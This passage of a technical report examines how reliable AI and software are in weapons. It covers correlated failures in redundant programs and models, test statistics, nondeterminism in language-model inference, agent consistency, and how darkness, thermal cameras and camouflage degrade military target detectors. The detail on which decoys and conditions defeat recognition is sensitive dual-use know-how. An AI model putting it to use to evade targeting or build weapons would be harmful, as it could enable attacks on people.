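For two channels that each fail once in 1,000 uses, with 10% of failures due to shared causes, the first term is one in 10,000 and the second is less than one in a million. The pair fails about once in 10,000 uses, whereas independent channels would fail together once in a million. A third channel barely improves this, since the shared causes disable it too. Reducing β to 1% would help far more, cutting joint failures to about one in 90,000 uses.

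The model's weak point is β, which engineers estimate from checklists and judgement because joint failures are usually too rare to count. For software faults in two identical programs that receive the same input in the same state, β is 100%.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile defence

In the 1970s, researchers proposed N-version programming as a remedy for identical faults. Separate teams write versions of the same program without contacting each other, and the computer takes a majority vote of the versions' outputs. The method works best if the teams make different mistakes.

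In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of an anti-missile program. Each version had to examine radar echoes, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. After each version had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all of them on the same one million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

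Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. About 127 such cases would be expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes involved geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them, measured at one of the points, is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles when they were supposed to compare the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding made the results differ in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

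Programs can fail together even if their authors never share a book or a teacher, because some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the probability that a newly written program fails on a particular input. One program's failure rate is the average of θ over all inputs, but the rate at which two programs both fail is the average of θ², which equals

(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If 99% of inputs are easy and every program handles them correctly, but each program has a 10% chance of failing on each of the other 1%, a single program fails on an average of one input in 1,000. Two programs both fail on an average of one input in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

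Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment can be criticized for using students as programmers and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. However, the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions, and later experiments also found more joint failures than independence predicts. Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the simple theory predicts, not that it is useless. The technical notes on road vehicles put the average gain from using different programs at a factor of ten to a hundred.

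AI has now made extra versions cheap to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents from several companies write programs to the 1986 specification in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry tests. In a million test cases, two or more versions failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if versions failed independently. Many versions made the same mistake when testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them if they form a long, flat triangle.

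Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. Most of this reduction came from outvoting one very bad version, which failed 10,469 times. At least one group in twenty still failed on 419 cases, because the majority was wrong.

### Shared mistakes in AI models

Learned components can also share mistakes, and researchers have recently measured how often they do. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ (0 if independent), both are wrong with probability

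p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. Both are wrong at the same time in 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent, and in up to 5% if not. A moderate correlation of 0.3 gives about 2.5%, five times the rate for independent errors.

The researchers had 15 language models judge whether statements were true, partly by reading the models' internal activity. In one set of tests, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the activity. Choosing a more accurate second model mattered more than choosing an unrelated one. Accuracy and independence can also conflict, since *Correlated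 Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar errors.

A majority vote can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the correct option, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

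*HiBug2* (2025) covers four programs that find objects in images, a task closer to recognising tanks than answering law questions is. The researchers sorted images into groups with a common feature and identified the tenth of the groups on which each program did worst. These worst groups overlapped between programs by 86% on average, when chance alone would give about 10%. For three programs that only classify images, the overlap was 31%. A second camera program may therefore be a poor check on the first, but nobody can say how poor without measuring that particular pair.

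Sensors that work on different principles are usually a better choice. Fog that hides a truck from a camera affects radar less, and radar's false alarms come from other things, such as metal roofs. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends such combinations for cars, but warns that they reduce shared causes of error without removing them. For example, a metal dummy tank heated from inside could deceive a camera, a radar and a heat sensor together.

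### Identical software in a swarm

A swarm of drones usually runs many copies of one program, so all the drones can make the same mistake. Suppose 100 drones each have a 1% chance of wrongly attacking something during a mission. On average there is one wrong attack per mission, whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, fewer than one mission in ten million has ten or more wrong attacks. If the drones always make the same mistake together, an average of 99 missions in 100 have no wrong attacks, and all 100 drones attack wrongly in the remaining one.

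Real swarms fall between these extremes because the drones see a scene from different angles. Random variation in the software may not make their errors differ much. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), researchers ran AI models repeatedly on the same images of tangled paths and asked for a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of a model on the same image both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model.

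Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, warned that a fault common to one type of weapon could make large numbers of them fail at once and that they might attack friendly forces. If a person must approve each attack, that person can stop after the first mistake. Without that approval, an average failure rate is a poor guide to the danger, and a commander also needs to know how many weapons could fail together.

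Correlated errors among copies of a drone also make tests less informative. If the errors of 100 copies have a correlation of 0.3, flying them all over one test scene gives about as much information on their failure rate as three independent trials, so adding scenes helps more than adding drones.

### How many trials without a failure are enough

Even a perfect test record leaves room for a surprisingly high failure rate. If a weapon fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, it gets through n trials without failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually ask which values of p would make such a clean record unlikely, with 5% as the limit. Setting

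(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, to one decimal place. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

With 95% confidence, n trials without failure support a claim that the failure rate is below about 3/n, but no stronger claim. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without failure, or about 4,700 trials if one failure occurs. Thirty test firings of an expensive interceptor without failure support only a claim that its failure rate is just under 10% or lower. For the drone that needed a false alarm rate of one in 2,000, testers would have to show it about 6,000 harmless objects without a false alarm.

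The "95% confidence" means that a weapon whose true failure rate is one in 1,000 would pass the test only 5% of the time. The chance that a weapon that has passed is good enough also depends on what people knew about it before the test, so it need not be 95%.

The rule limits the average failure rate over the conditions in the trials. If testers spread 3,000 trials without a failure evenly over ten kinds of weather, the 300 trials in fog support only the claim that the failure rate in fog is below 1%.

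Repairs and updates also weaken the evidence from testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failures gives confidence that it has not. Strictly, the count of failure-free running therefore restarts at zero after each repair. Some newer systems change even without a repair. Richard and colleagues observed that an AI agent that stores information from one use to the next is no longer quite the system that people tested a week earlier, so its test results go out of date.

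### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Three thousand trials are feasible for many systems, especially in a simulator, but some systems need far lower failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

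The two NASA researchers then examined ways round the problem. Engineers can repair each fault as it appears and use the trend to predict future reliability. For one program, the trend suggested that engineers would have to remove 23 faults and that finding the last would take 340,000 years. Returns diminish because testing finds the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in data from a command-and-control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

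Redundancy seems more promising, but someone has to show that the redundant versions fail independently. If three versions of a program each fail once in a million runs and their failures are independent, two of them fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli imagined versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, a joint failure would occur about once in ten billion hours, but the true rate might be once in ten million. Even at that higher rate, a 100-year test would probably include no joint failure, and the testers could easily mistake this for proof of independence.

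Systems that seldom have to act are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a month could in theory meet the same target after 16 days of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. The calculation applies less well to air-defence systems. Although such a system may have to decide whether to fire only a few times a year, its radar software works constantly, and a simulated attack that takes a tenth of a second omits much of what happens in a real one.

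Their conclusion has held up, although it concerns only what tests can show, not how reliable a system is. Daniels and Tudor noted that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but includes the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate such extreme reliability. A weapon may not need to be that reliable.

### Adding what people knew before the tests

Bayesian statistics offers a way to combine test results with other evidence. An observer first states a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and then updates it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini described the prior by two numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

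((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

For an observer who knows nothing beforehand, they set a to 1 and b to 0, which simplifies the formula to t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure then has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. To give it a 50% chance of running for another billion hours, testers must first run it for a billion hours without failure.

Prior knowledge can shorten the test, but nearly all the confidence must then come from that knowledge. When a equals 1, b counts as hours of earlier failure-free operation. Suppose an observer can test for only 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the system has an even chance of running another million hours without failure. The observer must start with b at 999,000, which is equivalent to assuming about 114 years of failure-free operation before the test.

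Evidence for such a belief can come from the record of the company or method that produced the software. If all n of its previous products met their targets, and the observer knew nothing about its success rate beforehand, the chance that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the next product misses its target. The calculation also requires the products to be similar, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs. They concluded that combining a good record with a long clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

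For some software, a more hopeful answer comes from a prior that includes a positive probability, q, that the program has no fault that could make it fail. Suppose proofs and inspections justify a q of 90%, and the program then handles 1,000 demands without failure. Under the least favourable assumption about how often a faulty program would fail, the chance that it handles the next 1,000 correctly is at least 97%. An observer who knew nothing beforehand would put it at 50%. But over the next million demands the guaranteed minimum falls back to about 90%, so the test adds almost nothing to the original belief.

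In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they could not name any such problem. Proofs of programs such as seL4 have since made a high q easier to defend for conventional code. The observer must still believe that the specification is right, that the tests resemble real use and that the testers noticed every failure. The prior must also come from separate evidence, because counting the same test results twice would create false confidence.

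For a learned component that recognises targets, q is practically zero. Its engineers know that it will mislabel some images, because different objects can look the same to its camera. They can base a prior on the error rates of earlier versions, but a new type of decoy or an unfamiliar landscape may make those rates irrelevant. A navy can therefore use this argument for the program that reads the hold switch, but it still needs thousands of realistic trials to test how the camera's images are labelled.

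## Repeatability experiments: the same input, different outputs

Testing a recognition program once on an image doesn't show whether it will respond the same way next time, so researchers run one system repeatedly on the same input. The best-documented experiments of this kind use language models, the programs behind chatbots. In some of these experiments, the outputs varied a lot even with every deliberate source of randomness switched off.

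### One question asked a thousand times

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, and picks one token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the token with the highest score, so the same question should always produce the same text.

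In September 2025, Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". Both are true, but the responses also differed in other ways later on.

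The order in which the chip's cores finished was not the cause. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on one chip, the results matched to the last bit. The company then multiplied a single row of numbers on its own and again as the first of 2,048 rows. This time the results for that row differed, although its numbers had not changed. On a server, the same effect changes a user's text in five steps:

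1. Requests from many users arrive at irregular times. The server processes the waiting requests together as a batch, which is large when the service is busy and small when it is quiet.
2. The chip's software divides the work according to the size of the batch. In a large batch, each core can calculate whole sums. In a small batch some cores would be idle, so the software may cut a long sum into parts, give them to different cores and add up the partial totals.
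3. Grouping the numbers differently changes the rounding, so the scores of the tokens differ in their last digits.
4. If two tokens have almost equal scores, this small difference can reverse their order.
5. The model reads everything it has written so far before it chooses the next token. After one token changes, all later choices start from a different text.

The server would repeat all its outputs exactly if it received the same requests in the same batches, so in that sense it is deterministic. But users cannot control other people's requests, so for each of them the service is nondeterministic. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against making language models deterministic, adds that a provider may replace the model with a newer version under the same name, which users also cannot control.

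### What identical answers cost

The remedy is to divide each sum the same way whatever the batch size. For example, the software can always cut a sum of 1,000 numbers into three parts of 256 and one of 232, even if this leaves some cores idle. When Thinking Machines rewrote the model's main operations this way, all 1,000 runs gave the same text.

The repeatable version was slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the repeatable version, or 42 after the company improved one routine. The company had made little effort to optimise its code, but others also found large slowdowns. *CoRun* (2026) reports that repeatable matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of a model's work, was up to 36 times slower. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single user who needs a repeatable answer can cut the whole batch's output by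 56%, because everyone's requests must then go through the slower routines.

*CoRun* and *LLM-42* both propose ways to make outputs repeatable with less overhead. *CoRun* pads batches to fixed shapes, because most operations give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch of a given shape. *LLM-42* generates text quickly, checks it against a slower repeatable run, and goes back to any point where the two differ. The system can correct text this way before anyone reads it, but a weapon can't undo a shot, so it would have to finish the check before firing.

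### Precision and hardware

Batch size is only one of the things that can change the rounding. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four fairly small language models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of graphics chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. Two were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was the less stable of these two on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. In bfloat16, the standard deviation across set-ups was 9 percentage points for its accuracy and about 9,000 tokens for the length of its answers. In single precision, both standard deviations fell to zero.

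The 9-point difference is less serious than it sounds, because each problem in a set of 30 is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point, although more than 90% of its outputs differed between set-ups. Most changes in wording therefore either did not change the final answer or had effects that cancelled out across the set. The outputs diverged where two tokens had nearly equal probabilities. In one case, one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

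Single precision takes about twice the memory and time of bfloat16. Yuan and colleagues propose a less demanding remedy, LayerCast, which stores the network's weights in 16 bits and converts each set to 32 bits just before using it. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full single precision, and with it fewer than 3.4% of texts still differed.

In a follow-up, *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explained why higher precision alone never brings that figure to zero. They compared three small models on three generations of Nvidia chips and measured the gap between the two highest token scores at 2.6 million points in the texts. At about 1% of these points the gap was below 0.1, so the leading token was at most about a tenth more likely than the next one. For small x, the share of points with a gap below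 x was roughly 0.1x.

Moving to another chip shifts the gap by some amount δ. The choice changes if the gap is smaller than δ and the shift goes in the right direction, which happens half the time. The probability of a change at one token is therefore roughly

p = ½ × 0.1 × δ,

and the probability that a text of L tokens changes somewhere is 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ. With bfloat16, the typical shift was 0.063, so p is about 0.3% and a text of 1,000 tokens has a 96% chance of changing. With LayerCast, the typical shift between two of the chips was 0.000018, and the chance falls to about one in 1,000. Ten times more precision makes changes ten times rarer, but some pairs of tokens will always be close enough to swap.

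Cooper and colleagues therefore fixed the order of additions in the parts of the network that do most of the arithmetic. Without a remedy, 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and test, produced different texts on at least two types of chip. LayerCast reduced this to at most 0.51%, and the fixed order to at most 0.08%, a single problem. The fixed order also ran faster. The one remaining difference came from a part of the network where they had not fixed the order.

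They also found that one model's standard instructions include the current date, so runs before and after midnight received different inputs. As a result, the choice of chip wrongly appeared to change the results on up to 37.6% of problems. Ladkin and colleagues' warning about clocks applies here, since a tester who forgets about the date will look for the fault in the hardware.

### A model on its own computer

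A drone that runs a model on its own computer doesn't share it with other users. If the model handles one request at a time, the batch size never changes and the effect that Thinking Machines found doesn't occur. The effect can still occur if the software processes all the objects in view in one batch, as in the earlier example of the two boats.

Different chips and number formats can still produce different outputs. Developers often use a lower precision to fit a model into a small computer, and *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) shows that this can change the model's output even at temperature zero. The paper's partial remedy adds less than 4% to response time for batches of up to four requests, but does not guarantee identical outputs. A team that tests a model in single precision on a server and then converts it to 16 bits for a drone has not tested exactly the system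 that the drone runs. After an accident, investigators who replay the drone's recorded images on a different chip may also fail to reproduce the mistake.

### From answers to actions

AI agents do more than write. They search, change records and spend money, so variation between runs can have practical consequences. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 research tasks from a test called GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another called τ-bench, with five runs of each task. Borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering, the researchers divided reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics:

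| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and need similar time and money |
| Robustness | How well success holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
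| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm results |

Outcome consistency has a simple formula. If p is the share of runs in which an agent completes a task, the task scores

(2p − 1)².

A task that the agent completes in four runs out of five has a p of 80% and scores (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36. The score is low because 4 of the 10 possible pairs of runs have different outcomes. A task scores 1 whether all runs succeed or all fail, because the formula measures only how consistent the outcomes are.

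Averaged over many tasks, the formula distinguishes between agents with the same accuracy. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each task scores 0.36, while one that always completes 80% of the tasks and never completes the rest scores 1. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.83 for OpenAI's model, so most of its failures fell on the same few tasks. Such failures are easier to deal with because a manager can keep those tasks away from the agent. But consistency also depends on the work. Princeton's *Agent* page for the same model lists an overall consistency of 0.84 on one test and only 0.61 on the other.

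Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87 across all 15 agents in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. With five runs per task, one run succeeded and the other failed in between 8% and 28% of pairs. The least accurate agent completed only 16.7% of its tasks but scored 0.80 because it failed so regularly. The agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they chose (0.77 to 0.90) than in the order they took them (0.58 to 0.78). Older accounts of the work give lower figures for outcome consistency because a mistake in the original formula gave zero to every task with mixed results.

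Rewording the instructions often reduced the agents' accuracy more than tool failures did. The agents kept 81% to 100% of their accuracy when tools failed, but 76% to 96% when the researchers rephrased the request without changing its meaning. Their confidence was also a weak predictor of success. In pairs of one success and one failure, the agents had been more confident in the success 54% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If a weapon's confidence were no better than this, an order to hold fire when unsure would stop many correct engagements and allow many wrong ones.

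Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models do not allow this, so some of the variation they measured may have come from deliberate random sampling. They concluded that reliability had improved much more slowly than accuracy. In *New Paper*, a plainer account, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that reliability could still be improving quickly. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would become fully reliable in about three years. The researchers doubted that it would, because they expected the step from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

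### Sixteen right answers in a row

Newer models still make occasional mistakes on questions that most people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 of these questions for *Humanity's First Exam*, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four. Questions in a family need the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. The researchers put each question to each of 18 models six times. From the results, they calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for a total of 16 right answers.

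The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but passed 86% of families on average. Much of the drop arises because one wrong answer fails the whole family. If a model had an independent 3% chance of error on every answer, it would pass 61% of families. If it always failed the same 3% of questions, and these fell in different families, it would pass 88%. The actual figure is close to 88%, so the best models must mostly be failing the same questions each time.

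OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best. It was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and had a 97.5% chance of being right four times in a row on the same question. When it was wrong, it was nearly always wrong again. Weaker models varied more. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 68.7% on a single try and 52.6% when it had to be right four times in a row. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from consistent failures and half from variation between runs. Some of that variation was deliberate, because the models ran at their usual temperature.

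Consistent mistakes were still hard to predict. When one of the twelve best models had trouble with a family of four questions, it usually failed on just one and answered the other three correctly every time. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, though the other three caused hardly any trouble. A tester who tried only those three would have concluded that the models had the skill.

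Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the failure rates do not apply to ordinary questions. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering 91% of a sample of the final questions correctly. But 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, and reading images correctly matters for weapons. Giving Google's Gemini 4 Carbon more time to reason raised its pass rate from 55% to 98% on mathematical families, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

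### Training the same network twice

The experiments above all used finished networks, but training with a different random seed also adds variation. In 2021, Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen tested the sources of randomness in training one at a time and found that each made the finished networks differ by a similar amount. Even changing one bit of the starting weights led to a very different network.

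Such networks usually have almost the same average accuracy. Donglin Zhuang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the randomness hardly affected overall accuracy but affected accuracy on some parts of the data much more. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google compared networks that detected eye disease in photographs and differed only in their seeds. The networks performed almost equally well on pictures from familiar cameras, but varied more on pictures from a type of camera that was absent from the training data.

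A 2025 study by Oskar van der Wal and colleagues covered 50 training runs of small language models, with ten random seeds for each of five sizes. Most runs developed in much the same way, but a few went wrong. An engineer who had trained only one network could not have known whether it was typical.

Two networks that each classify 95% of images correctly may disagree on as many as 10% of them, if they make their mistakes on different images. A manufacturer that retrains a weapon's network with a new random seed therefore has to test the new network, even if its average accuracy is unchanged.

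### Language models and missile seekers

None of these experiments tested a weapon. A missile's seeker, the sensor and software that guide it to a target, may use a small recognition network that gives one label per image. A language model instead makes thousands of choices in a row, each depending on the ones before it. Rounding can change the seeker's label only when two labels have nearly equal scores, and the seeker labels a new image a fraction of a second later. Variation between runs is therefore probably less of a problem for seekers than for chatbots, unless the weapon fires on a single image. The results for agents are more relevant to command systems that use language models to plan operations.

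Removing the variation does not make the answers better, just as fixing the seed does not improve a network. When Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of additions, one model's accuracy on school mathematics problems was 93.93%, the same as with LayerCast. The model got the same problems wrong on every run, about 6% of the total.

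## Perception experiments: learned recognition in unfamiliar conditions

Repeating one input shows how much a program's output varies, but a weapon in use mostly receives inputs that nobody has tested. In several experiments from 2026, distribution shifts such as darkness, camouflage or a different camera cut the scores of recognition networks by a third or more, and the networks often gave no sign that anything was wrong.

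### How researchers measure the loss

Researchers train a network on one collection of images and test it twice, once on similar images held out of training and once on images in which a condition has changed. The difference between the scores is the loss in performance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), for example, compares a detector's score in clear air with its scores at ten levels of fog.

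Photographs of rare conditions are scarce, so researchers often alter ordinary ones. The usual formula for haze, smoke or dust gives each point of the image the brightness

J·t + A·(1 − t),

where J is the point's brightness in clear air, t is the share of its light that reaches the camera, and A is the brightness of the haze. If t is 25%, the contrast between a person and the ground shrinks to a quarter. Nothing else in the picture changes, so any loss must come from the haze. But real smoke is less regular than the formula, and *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) warns that networks trained on artificial images may do worse on real ones.

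A detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a confidence score. Testers count a box as correct if it overlaps the true outline enough. The miss rate is the share of real objects without a correct box, and precision is the share of boxes that are correct. Many papers combine the two in one figure from 0 to 100, mean average precision (mAP), which averages precision as the confidence threshold varies. But a weapon in use has only one threshold, and *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that mAP does not directly show how many objects the detector misses at that threshold.

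### Darkness, smoke and dust

In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), both at Flower Mound High School, trained three types of detector to find missing people in drone photographs, using clear daylight images from two datasets. They set each detector's threshold once, on clear images, because a search team cannot adjust it for every change in the weather. They then tested the detectors on images altered in nine ways, at three strengths each.

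Rain made the detectors miss at most 11% of the people they had found in clear weather on one dataset. At about 4.5% of the original light, equivalent to a dim dusk, all three detectors found nobody in either dataset. The result was almost the same in 300 real night photographs from drones, with only 2 of 759 people found. Smoke and dust reduced contrast by nearly the same amount, but one detector still found 39% of people in smoke and only 6% in dust, so a tester can't predict the loss in dust from the loss in smoke.

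Further training on moderately dark images raised the share of people found in the darkest artificial images by 6 to 19 percentage points, but the gain did not carry over to real night photographs. Vinaykumar and Kamasani also noted that the detector gives no warning when it misses people. An operator sees an empty frame whether nobody is there or the detector has missed everyone.

### Thermal cameras

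Thermal cameras record heat instead of reflected light, so they work at night. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, trained detectors to find small drones in thermal video. One detector had a mean average precision (mAP) of 75 on new videos from its own dataset, but at the chosen threshold it missed 54% of the drones. Another missed 42%, and 37% of its detections were false. The first detector missed 99.9% of the drones in a different dataset, which was filmed from the air with a camera that shows heat as colours instead of shades of grey.

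For one of the datasets, two cameras filmed the same flights, which made the effect of the camera easier to see. A detector trained on images from the higher-resolution camera scored 61 on the other camera's images, almost as high as a detector trained on those images (63). A detector trained on the lower-resolution images scored only 46 on the higher-resolution ones, compared with 69 for a detector trained on them. A manufacturer that replaces a weapon's camera, even with one of higher resolution, therefore has to test recognition again.

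The detector's miss rate also varied with the background. It missed 12% of drones over water and 64% in front of buildings, although buildings were the background in 43% of its training images. When a drone was about as warm as its background, the miss rate rose from 38% to 65%. Thermal cameras also adjust their contrast automatically, and after one abrupt adjustment the detector lost a drone that was still visible. Lenhard and colleagues did not test worn cameras, but they found blur, noise and lens reflections in the existing datasets.

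Detectors lose some accuracy between datasets because one dataset is harder than another. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, separated this effect from unfamiliarity for a detector that finds vehicles in thermal images from drones. The detector scored 63.3 on new images from its three training datasets, 50.8 on a fourth dataset with a similar viewpoint, and 25.6 on a fifth, filmed from only 5 to 20 metres up. When it was also trained on real thermal images from the fifth dataset, it still scored only 52.3 there. Unfamiliarity therefore explains about 27 of the 38 points lost on the fifth dataset.

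The researchers recovered up to 16 of those 27 points without any thermal images of the new area. They used an AI image generator to turn colour photographs of the area into artificial thermal images, then trained the detector on these and greyscale versions of the photographs. A military force could do the same only if it had suitable photographs of the area beforehand.

### Camouflage and military vehicles

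Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector to tell 15 types of military vehicle apart, using 24 photographs of each. Its mean average precision was 86.6 on vehicles without camouflage and 56.8 on vehicles under foliage, netting or special camouflage covers. Using an AI image editor to add camouflage to some of the training photographs raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9. Drawing black bars across the vehicles instead raised it to 62.6, so part of the benefit came from practice with partly hidden objects. Most of these photographs were close-ups from the ground, in which the vehicle was easy to see and only its type was hard to determine. Vehicles often appear much smaller in images from a drone.

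*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available detectors on 80 unpublished military videos from France and Norway. The detectors were trained mainly on everyday photographs, but they only had to find people and vehicles, not identify types of tank. The best detector scored 29.3. For small objects seen from the air, none reached 10 under a stricter rule about how closely the boxes drawn by the detectors must fit the objects. This rule exaggerates the failure somewhat, because it penalized some boxes for leaving out a tank's gun barrel.

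Further training on civilian drone images raised the best detector's score on aerial videos from 18.7 to 25.8, but lowered its score on ground-level videos from 29.7 to 21.9. Training that improves recognition in one condition can therefore worsen it in another. Weapon makers can train on military images, so these scores show how the lack of such images hurts recognition, not how well fielded weapons recognise targets.

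### Whether erratic flight warns of danger

A detector gives no warning when it misses an object, but a drone's movements may show that its software is having trouble. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) studied this in more than 5,000 simulated flights with PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. In each search, a program kept one box in the drone's path fixed and adjusted a second to create difficult gaps. It ran each layout nine or ten times, because the drone did not always take the same route.

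Three of the researchers then labelled 731 flights by majority vote. They called a flight unsafe if the drone came within a metre of a box or otherwise risked a collision, and uncertain if it moved erratically. They also built a monitor that uses only the drone's heading. It is a network that compresses five seconds of headings into a few numbers and then reconstructs them. Because it learned from untroubled flights, it reconstructs normal turns well and erratic ones badly. A large error over several periods sets off an alarm.

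| | Varied layouts (189 flights) | Layouts designed to cause failures (542 flights) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain flights that were unsafe | 16 of 32 (50%) | 123 of 166 (74%) |
| Unsafe flights that showed uncertainty | 16 of 25 (64%) | 123 of 138 (89%) |
| Unsafe flights that the monitor caught | 13 of 25 (52%) | 120 of 138 (87%) |
| Flights with an alarm that were unsafe | 13 of 30 (43%) | 120 of 162 (74%) |

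The monitor caught 182 of the 198 erratic flights and raised only 10 false alarms. On average, its first alarm came 42 to 50 seconds before the drone was within a metre of a box, which would give a pilot time to take over. But in 24 of the 163 unsafe flights the drone flew steadily into danger, so even a perfect detector of hesitation would have missed them.

The percentages do not apply to ordinary flights, because the search program looked for difficult layouts. The simulation also had no wind or moving obstacles. The 189 flights used only 21 layouts, so they provide less evidence than 189 independent flights would.

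### Calibration in familiar and unfamiliar conditions

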